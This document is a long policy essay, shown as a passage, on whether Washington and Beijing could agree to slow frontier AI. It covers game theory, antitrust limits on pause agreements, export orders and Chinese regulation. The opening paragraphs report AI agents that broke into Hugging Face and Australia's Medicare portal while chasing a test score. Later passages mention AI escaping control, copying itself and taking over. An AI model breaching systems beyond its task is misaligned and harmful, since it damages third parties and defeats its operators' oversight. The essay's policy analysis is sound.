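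This motive makes the case more relevant to Beijing. The agents were chasing a test score, and nobody had ordered them to attack an American company, so they could just as easily have gone through a Chinese one. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish their models on Hugging Face, so they had a stake in its security. An OpenAI agent also breached the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though Australia had no part in building or testing the agent.

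The incidents show that an accident in one country can affect others, but none threatened any government's hold on power. OpenAI contained its agents, and neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government is Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers that disclosed such break-ins, are both American. A Chinese official could conclude that advanced AI is dangerous, or only that American laboratories are careless and should slow down unilaterally. Chinese laboratories may have had similar accidents without disclosing them.

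### What Beijing wants to control

Chinese officials talk readily about AI escaping control. On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The day before, Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the official list of AI risks and recommends ways to deal with them. The first version, from 2024, already mentioned AI that might one day copy itself and try to take control from humans. But the framework is guidance with no legal force of its own.

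China's binding rules on AI mostly deal with control of content rather than the risk of losing control of AI itself. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces these rules to the party's worry about what citizens read and watch. Until late 2022, "AI safety" in China largely meant control of content. Rules on recommendation algorithms required companies to promote "positive energy", and a 2023 draft on chatbots required truthful training data and outputs, which no developer could guarantee. Senior academics close to the government only later began to warn of losing control of AI. In 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

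China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wants the country to speed up work on a system to manage AI security risks, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that he warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. Washington also worries about infrastructure, but no American government would sign an agreement to protect the Communist Party's ideology.

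The party also fears unemployment. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes how fears that AI will displace workers have risen sharply over two years and apparently reached high officials. The party now worries about the public's anxiety as well as the job losses. Slowing the development of frontier AI would only partly help, because companies can replace many workers with models they already have.

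Beijing still did not welcome the American calls for a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, Guo complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei's essay had made the proposal easy to reject. According to the Associated Press, it warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Guo was answering a proposal that combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind, so his answer is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an offer on equal terms. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, in the Carnegie Endowment's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical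 of the idea, much as Americans are, but don't reject it outright.

### Whether China is racing

Beijing would give up less by slowing down if it were not racing to build AGI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that it was not. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that the leadership had not made it a national goal, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing's plans concentrated on spreading AI through the economy, known as diffusion. The Carnegie Endowment describes a 2025 State Council plan that aims to bring AI applications to 90% of large parts of the economy, from factories to municipal services, within five years.

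Some of the people who describe a race stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to China's 2017 AI plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to the plan with a sponsored magazine article comparing the contest to the space race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that American AI companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

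China has no state-led AI effort like the Manhattan Project, but some Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI or superintelligence. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI. American developers began racing without a Manhattan Project, so the lack of one in China shows only that the state is not leading a race there. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may also feel compelled to race if it hears often enough that a race is under way.

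On balance, the Chinese government seems to care more about getting useful AI adopted widely than about reaching superintelligence first. That should make a limit on frontier training easier for Beijing to accept, since factories and city governments could keep adopting existing models. Wide adoption also gives Beijing more reason to fear runaway agents, because an agent can disrupt more services if more of them depend on AI. But if Beijing doubts that superintelligence is near, it has little reason to let foreigners inspect its data centres to prevent it.

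### Brakes and guardrails in Washington

In September, Trump dismissed the danger as made up. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, reported that he rejected AI safety rules three times in three days. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. In a phone call played to a conference in Los Angeles, he called the idea of AI taking over the world "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

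Trump's tone softened in the autumn. At a rally in Arizona on 14 October he said that superintelligence could become "too super" and that people had to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in an interview broadcast on 8 November he said "I don't mind guardrails" and offered to work on them with Democrats. His party had just lost heavily in the midterm elections, so the offer may have had more to do with Congress than with a new fear of AI. In the same interview he rejected any rule that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Eleven days later, in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that he opposed "robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely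 good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*.

Throughout these months, Trump feared falling behind China more than anything AI might do by itself. He also told his interviewer that China "has no guardrails". That is false in general, since Chinese developers have to register their generative AI services and label AI-generated content, but those rules do not limit how powerful a model may be. If Trump believes that Beijing restrains nothing, he will expect China to race, and in an assurance problem that expectation is enough to make the United States race too.

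Other parts of the administration take some dangers more seriously than his speeches suggest. An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release. According to GCSP, it concentrates on cybersecurity and rules out compulsory licences. In May, Bessent spoke of a protocol with Beijing to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

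Weapons and hacking tools in private hands may be the clearest danger that both governments recognise, but addressing it would require much more of China than of the United States. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, it can't take the model back from a terrorist. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. Chinese developers publish many of theirs, and The Wire China expects Beijing to keep supporting this because it wins China goodwill and influence abroad. A serious protocol would eventually require China to stop publishing its most capable models.

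### Whether Chinese caution is cheap talk

A country that is behind benefits if the leader slows down, so sceptics can dismiss Chinese statements about safety as an attempt to hold the United States back. Game theory gives them some support. In the assurance problem, a side that secretly plans to race gets a payoff of 2 if the other holds back and only 1 if the other races. Each side therefore has reason to promise restraint whether or not it plans to race, a point the mathematician Robert Aumann made about such games in 1990. A promise is informative only if a side would lose something by making it falsely.

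Beijing's reaction in September does not fit the sceptics' theory well. If it had only wanted to slow the leader, it could have praised the American executives who proposed to slow down, but it complained of fear-mongering instead.

China's domestic rules are better evidence of what its government fears than its speeches are, because the rules cost Chinese companies money. Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing has tightened control when it felt technologically strong and loosened it when it felt behind. Between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese companies dominated markets such as facial recognition, the government imposed new rules on algorithms and punished its largest technology firms. Then, as China's economy was weakening, ChatGPT showed that the country had fallen behind. Regulators softened the 2023 draft rules on chatbots within three months, after academics objected and companies such as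 Baidu lobbied. A leading Chinese scholar described the mood with a phrase common in party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

In those same years Beijing became more active in international talks about AI safety while it relaxed its rules at home, as the sceptics would predict. But the earlier crackdown suggests that Chinese leaders will accept serious harm to keep control when they think the country can withstand it. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, they began to tighten control again, and some of the company's employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

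This record is good evidence that Beijing fears losing control of information and of its companies, but much weaker evidence that it fears losing control of AI. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that AI safety had risen among the government's priorities but was still linked to geopolitical competition. Beijing could show concern about losing control of AI more clearly by ordering a Chinese developer to hold back a powerful model until it passed a test of whether it could escape its operators' control. Washington has not required this either, since its own testing scheme is voluntary.

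### When order calls for more AI

A government that sincerely fears disorder may still respond by building more AI. China began installing AI surveillance widely in the late 2010s, and the State Council's diffusion plan lists better governance among its aims. Singer and Sheehan point out that recommendation algorithms at first threatened the party line but could also strengthen it. Officials may also have become less afraid of chatbots, because a forbidden answer reaches one user rather than the millions who could see a forbidden post. Developers registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

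This is a strong objection to limits on how governments use AI, but a weaker one to limits on frontier training. Facial recognition cameras do not need the most advanced models, so Beijing could stop training larger models and still keep its surveillance system. Defence against hackers is a harder case, because a defender with last year's model may lose to an attacker with this year's. Defenders would not fall behind if everyone stopped at the same level, but an official who expects the other country to cheat will want the newest model for protection, even if he does not want to attack anyone.

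### What company leaders stand to lose

Fear of AI's dangers has not been enough to stop companies from racing. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. Anthropic and its competitors have still continued to build more powerful models. Trump and Xi have sounded far less alarmed in public than these company leaders.

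Company leaders have different interests from governments when a disaster would be large but limited. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a model that would add $20 billion to its value, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion and the release is profitable. Society's expected loss is $50 billion, and a government that had to repair all the damage would block the release unless the public gained more than that.

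Governments can ignore harm to others in the same way. If four-fifths of the damage fell on foreign countries, a government that cared only about its own citizens would count only $1 trillion, an expected loss of $10 billion. It would weigh the accident just as the company does. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could correct this by making each government responsible for damage in the other's country, but neither has offered to accept that responsibility.

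Chief executives and presidents have almost the same interest in preventing the worst disasters. If humans permanently lost control of AI, a chief executive would lose as much as a president, and neither could shift the harm onto others. But they differ in how much they could reduce the danger. If Amodei stopped Anthropic's development, he would still be exposed to whatever OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek built, so the danger would fall only a little. A president who stopped every American developer at once would reduce it much more, if the developers obeyed.

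## Who can make developers comply

A promise to slow down takes effect only when a company's managers tell its engineers not to start a training run. Enforcing that order requires someone to detect a run that starts anyway and a penalty for the company. Companies can act quickly, as Anthropic did when it postponed its pretraining without legislative approval, but Anthropic has almost no leverage over a rival that continues. Governments can threaten developers with much heavier penalties, although neither the US nor China has a law designed to slow down frontier AI.

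### What competitors may promise one another

If OpenAI and Google signed a contract to pause and Google resumed early, OpenAI could complain and end its own pause. It probably couldn't win damages, because American courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that break competition law. The two companies couldn't keep a newcomer out either. If they persuaded cloud companies not to serve it, they would risk a second violation, an illegal boycott.

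Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds are illegal per se, so courts won't consider any justification for them. Agreements to limit output are the classic example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop making products.

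Felstead applies the law to the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which several developers stop when one model fails a safety test. The table gives his conclusions and the view in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* on exchanging warnings.

| What the developers do | Position under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks, vulnerabilities and misuse | Probably lawful |
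| Pause separately, each by its own decision | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each sign a contract with the same auditor, whose verdict can stop them all | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still holds back another's products |
| Sign an agreement with one another to pause | Could be illegal per se |
| Obey a statute that orders a pause | Lawful, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy |

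To prove an illegal agreement, a plaintiff would cite the same terms that would make a pause work, such as checks, duties to notify and penalties.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that price competition would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Some lawyers think AI is different. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. But Clubic also describes a European case that helps explain why enforcers distrust such cooperation. Carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to clean them more than the law required, and the European Commission fined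 them about $1 billion.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's xAI). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their chiefs endorsed the essay, and that this agreement made paid subscriptions less valuable. The claim looks weak, because endorsing a slowdown is different from agreeing to carry one out, and the companies had announced no joint slowdown. The lawsuit could still discourage restraint, because if Google now postponed a model by six weeks, as Anthropic did, the plaintiffs could cite the delay as evidence of a deal.

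Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together. It is therefore much safer legally for rival developers to ask for a law that slows all of them down than to agree among themselves to slow down.

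### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let developers hold certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

The officials who would enforce antitrust law were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because having both could protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. OpenAI had already been working on safety with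 Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Lehane may be right that companies can discuss safety without a waiver, but that doesn't establish that they could agree to slow development without one.

New guidance is more likely than an exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors at the end of the Biden administration, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into writing new ones. In September Stanley Woodward, then running the department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Mondaq reports that he alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement doesn't cover strategic plans, so a version for AI would reassure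 companies that they can share warnings, which is probably lawful already, but would do little to help them agree to a pause.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter may influence a court, but it doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Only Congress could protect companies from those suits. The existing statute on joint research ventures protects a pacing agreement only in part, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

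### The Chinese rule, and a pact across the Pacific

Chinese law comes closer to explicitly covering an agreement between developers to pause. Article 17 of the *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2022)* prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technologies or products. Another article allows exceptions, including some for the public interest, if the agreement does not severely restrict competition and consumers share the benefits.

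The Communist Party can influence how officials apply the rule, because an amendment adopted by the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2022) requires them to follow the party's leadership in anti-monopoly work. Chinese developers could therefore pause together if Beijing wanted them to, but it would be unwise to do so without asking first.

Both countries' laws can also apply to agreements made abroad, so a pact between OpenAI and DeepSeek would have to satisfy both. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices and limiting exports, and won about $147 million in 2013. The manufacturers said Chinese law had required their conduct, and China's commerce ministry supported them in court. In 2021 an American appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for Chinese law. A government order can therefore protect companies from liability they would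 face under a private agreement, but these manufacturers spent 16 years in litigation first.

### What Washington can order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it would disable both models for all customers to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

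The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, but never one this broad. American rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, which would explain how an export order applied to Anthropic's staff.

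No company could have imposed this order on a competitor. But the order stopped people from using two finished models and did not bar Anthropic from training the next one. If the department applied the same power to an unfinished model, it could remove foreign researchers from the project while their American colleagues continued working.

Anthropic objected that the government had shown it only one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that this revealed only what other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Beijing would also have reason to prefer a statute, because it would be unlikely to slow down its developers in exchange for a secret letter that Washington might withdraw after 18 days.

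Washington has other powers over developers. In 2023 Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, that made them report their largest training runs. Trump later revoked the order. If national defence requires it, the act also lets a president decide who gets scarce supplies first, and those supplies might include chips. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, so a government that controlled their output could limit a developer without entering its offices.

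### What Beijing can order

Since August 2023, a Chinese developer has had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Officials can delay a product until it passes. But the rules exempt models that are not offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a dangerous system for its own use without registering it.

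The Chinese Communist Party can put pressure on companies without using AI rules. In November 2020 regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was to begin. The offering would have been the largest in history at the time. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in a speech. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). The same month a state-backed company took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats.

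The party also has committees inside most large private companies. They give officials a way to learn what managers are doing, though they do not usually run the business. A Chinese founder told to stop a training run would know what happened to Ma and would be unlikely to challenge the instruction in court.

### Twenty laboratories instead of 50,000 exporters

Andrade argues in China Focus that governments can control AI more easily than trade. He starts by noting that American tariffs and export controls have failed to separate the US and Chinese economies. He then borrows three conditions for economic pressure to work from the political scientist William Norris. The country applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have nowhere else to buy the goods, and the concession demanded must be small enough for the target to accept.

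None of these conditions held in the trade war. Several large American chipmakers earned more in China than at home. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept growing because companies bought through Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. China would not accept permanent dependence on American technology.

Andrade expects AI to be different because companies have not yet built a comparable network around model training. A manufacturer can avoid a tariff by sending goods through Vietnam, but a developer can't avoid a technical standard that way if both countries test models against it. He wants the two governments to agree on pre-release tests for three dangers: a model improving itself without human approval, helping design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks on its own.

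He is less convincing when he describes every frontier laboratory as closely tied to the state. This is broadly true in China, but OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their money from customers and investors. He mentions in his own essay that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's model Claude because the company had insisted on guarantees about how the military would use it. Even if officials can summon a chief executive by name, the executive may still refuse to comply.

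The number of developers may not stay small either. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, a similar one in three years would need about 3,700 at the slowest of those rates, or 100 at a tenfold yearly improvement. Hundreds of companies could then build what only a few can build now, and the number of developers would be closer to that of Andrade's exporters than to his twenty laboratories.

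### Where these powers run out

No federal statute requires a general licence to train or release a frontier model. The unpublished licensing arrangement for new models gives officials some influence, but they would struggle to use it to enforce a pause against a developer willing to sue. Congress exempted decisions under the export control act from most ordinary court review, though a company could still challenge them on constitutional grounds.

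The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government in the 1990s over a rule that required a licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 an appeals court panel decided that his code was speech and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first, and the judges never settled the question. A developer of open-weight models could raise the question again.

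Responsibility is also divided among agencies. In Washington, the Commerce Department controls exports, the Justice Department and the FTC regulate cooperation between companies, and the Treasury leads the talks with China. On 2 June 2026, a presidential order praised the administration for cutting the bureaucracy AI developers faced. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter.

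Authority over AI is also divided in Beijing, despite single-party rule. The internet regulator registers chatbots, the industry ministry supports the companies that make them, the planning commission promotes their use, and the commerce ministry handles the dialogue with Washington. Seven bodies signed the 2023 rules on generative AI. A senior leader can overrule them all, but only if he gives the matter his attention.

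Neither government can recall an open-weight model. A model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a disk that anyone can buy. If a dangerous model were already in circulation, a ban on training new ones would not stop people from running it. Even if a developer never released a model, nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

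The powers described so far apply to companies, but governments can also build AI themselves. China's registration rules do not cover military laboratories, and an American export order would hardly stop the Pentagon from using its own model. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and may keep inspectors out of military data centres. Each government can enforce the rules on its own developers, but only the other government has an interest in catching it if it breaks them itself.

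### Bargaining at two tables

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains both with a foreign government and with legislators, officials, companies and voters at home. Putnam calls the agreements that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

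Suppose Washington and Beijing negotiate a joint slowdown and disagree over how many months American models may stay ahead of Chinese ones. Beijing will accept any lead up to six months. The president will accept any lead of at least three, so the two could settle anywhere between three and six. If enough senators insist on at least five, the president can truthfully tell Xi that he can't go lower, and the United States gets a better deal. If they insist on eight, there is no deal, although the two leaders could have reached one by themselves.

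Domestic opposition strengthens a negotiator until it makes agreement impossible. It gives Trump an advantage over Xi, who would find it harder to claim that China's legislature limits what he can concede. But Xi can more credibly promise to deliver what he signs, because he is less exposed to what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but can't get it approved at home.

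The US Senate can reject a treaty that the president has signed. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block it. In 1999 only 48 senators voted for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton had signed three years earlier. The United States still conducted no nuclear tests for more than 25 years after the vote, because it did not think it needed to. It would be less likely to respect an unratified limit on AI, since American developers want to train their next models as soon as they can.

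A president could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, as Obama did with Iran. But the agreement would not give him any new legal power over the companies he had promised to slow down. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not by himself turn a treaty obligation into domestic law when the treaty did not already have that force. An agreement to slow AI development would probably also need a statute, which Congress would have to pass while the companies lobbied.

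Company leaders who negotiate with rivals also have to satisfy their own directors, investors and employees, but this is a much smaller group than the one political leaders have to satisfy. Amodei didn't need a supermajority to delay a model by six weeks, so his successor could reverse the policy just as easily.

### Companies that lobby the state

Barnett expects AI companies to use their growing wealth to oppose restraint. He argues that their leaders tend to believe in advanced AI, stand to gain enormously from building it, and may use their own models to persuade the public. He cites one case in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked critics of the industry. But he classifies company influence as reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model.

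Plenty of evidence shows that companies try to influence the state. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. Transformer reports that the site warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and several of his AI advisers came from technology investors or AI companies.

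According to a New Yorker report recounted in Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

All this shows the companies' effort and access to officials more clearly than it shows control over policy. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it judged models by their size rather than by how people used them, and a year later he signed a milder law. The administration that took the industry's donations also shut off Anthropic's best models with a letter. Companies often cancel out one another's lobbying, as when Anthropic asked for tighter export controls and Nvidia called such controls misguided. They are more likely to win when they agree, and most of them would oppose a long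 halt.

Companies can also capture a government by asking for rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Andrew Ferguson suspects this motive, and Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the same complaint about Amodei's proposal. A licensing law could both slow the leading companies and protect them from competitors. Which effect was larger would depend on details such as whether the rules applied to small developers whose models posed little danger.

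### How DuPont came to support a treaty

Industry can also make a treaty easier to reach. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed limits for the next decade and cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely.

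In 1986 DuPont changed its position and announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs. Scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and environmental lawyers had sued to make the American government regulate the gases. If the United States acted alone, DuPont would lose business to European producers that could still sell them. An international limit would apply to those producers too, and it would create a market for substitutes, which cost more and were made by methods few companies knew.

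In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988. Later that month DuPont said it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 the parties to the protocol agreed to phase them out.

When DuPont, a powerful opponent of limits on CFCs, changed its mind, it widened the range of agreements that could win approval in the United States, which Putnam calls the win-set. But the company moved only after it began to expect regulation at home. Governments also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the Montreal Protocol and, in 1990, set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, neither of which an industry pact could have done. China joined the protocol in 1991.

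Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days resembles DuPont's position in one way: Anthropic has already slowed down voluntarily and wants its competitors to do the same. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell its customers a substitute. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on frontier models for their revenue and have no substitute to sell. Google could fund a long pause with its advertising business.

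## Why one side's gain can look like the other's loss

Google's advertising income would leave it stronger relative to Anthropic and OpenAI after a pause, even if the pause made all three safer. Political scientists call such an advantage over a rival a relative gain. Companies worry about relative gains, but states have more reason to. The law stops a winning developer from seizing a loser's data centres. The loser's engineers can go to work for the winner, and its investors may own shares in both companies. The citizens of a country that falls behind have no such fallback, and no court will protect them if a stronger country uses its advantage.

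### How a deal that helps both sides can fail

In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the worry as a formula. If a state gains V from a deal and its partner gains W, the deal is worth

V − k(W − V)

to the state, where k measures how much it minds the gap. Suppose an agreement on AI would give the United States 2 and China 5. If k is 0, Washington values the agreement at 2 and signs. If k is 1, it values the agreement at 2 − 3, or −1, and refuses, although it would have been better off with the deal than without it.

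The same worry can turn an assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance problem described earlier, each side got 3 from mutual restraint, while a lone racer got 2 and its rival got 0. A side that cares about the gap also counts its lead of 2, weighted by k, so racing alone is worth 2 + 2k. If k is above one-half, this is more than 3, and racing is the better choice even for a side that trusts the other to hold back. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, k would have to be above 4, because the paper rates mutual restraint so much higher than winning.

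Robert Powell objected in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states mind a rival gaining more only when the rival could use its advantage against them. If using force would be too damaging for the rival itself, they should care very little about the gap. The United States traded for decades with a China that was growing much faster, and objected strongly only when it began to see China as a military threat.

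A large shared danger also makes the gap matter less. If the agreement in the example also spared each country a loss of 4 from an accident, the gains would rise to 6 and 9. The gap would still be 3, so even with k at 1, Washington would value the agreement at 6 − 3 = 3 and sign.

Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), found that worry about the other side's gain does the most harm when there are only two parties. Suppose an agreement gives China a gain of 5 and the United States a gain of 2, while a third country of similar strength stays outside and gains nothing. If the United States compares its gain with the average of its two rivals' gains, which is 2.5, it falls behind by only 0.5 instead of 3, and it signs. Several companies compete at the frontier of AI, but no third state comes close to the United States and China, so each government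 is more sensitive to the other's gain.

### What an AI lead could be used for

Nuclear weapons make it very unlikely that either country would invade the other, but they have not deterred hacking. By Powell's reasoning, a country should therefore worry most about a rival's lead in AI when it can be used for cyberattacks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, calls modern AI models the most powerful hacking weapons ever created. He thinks attacks, military operations and spying that use Chinese AI may soon be the greatest threat to American security.

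Beijing has the same fear about American models, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance. They are also moving towards a rule that would keep China's most capable models closed and restrict them to approved users. Washington licenses American models partly because it suspects that someone in China could use them to attack American infrastructure. Both governments have thus moved towards limiting releases because they fear each other, though fear of AI itself had not led them to do so.

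The Shenzhen understanding about human involvement does not limit how good either army's battlefield systems may become. McGuire doubts that the two countries would give up the advantages of AI in any military task except the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Taiwan makes the rivalry more dangerous because its factories produce most of the advanced chips that American developers use. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were about to reach AGI, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. He also thinks uncertainty about who is ahead could tempt either country to attack the other's data centres.

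Whether one side's gain is the other's loss depends largely on whether the first country to build self-improving AI would stay ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the winner would begin a "hundred-year dynasty". The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues instead that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a permanent advantage.

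A calculation supports part of each view. Suppose a country is six months ahead when its AI begins to do research, and progress then becomes ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. But if the rival's research speeds up in the same way, it still reaches every later stage six months after the leader. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to stop its rival. An official who thinks that is possible has a high k and can expect little help from a court or an ally.

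### How large the American lead is

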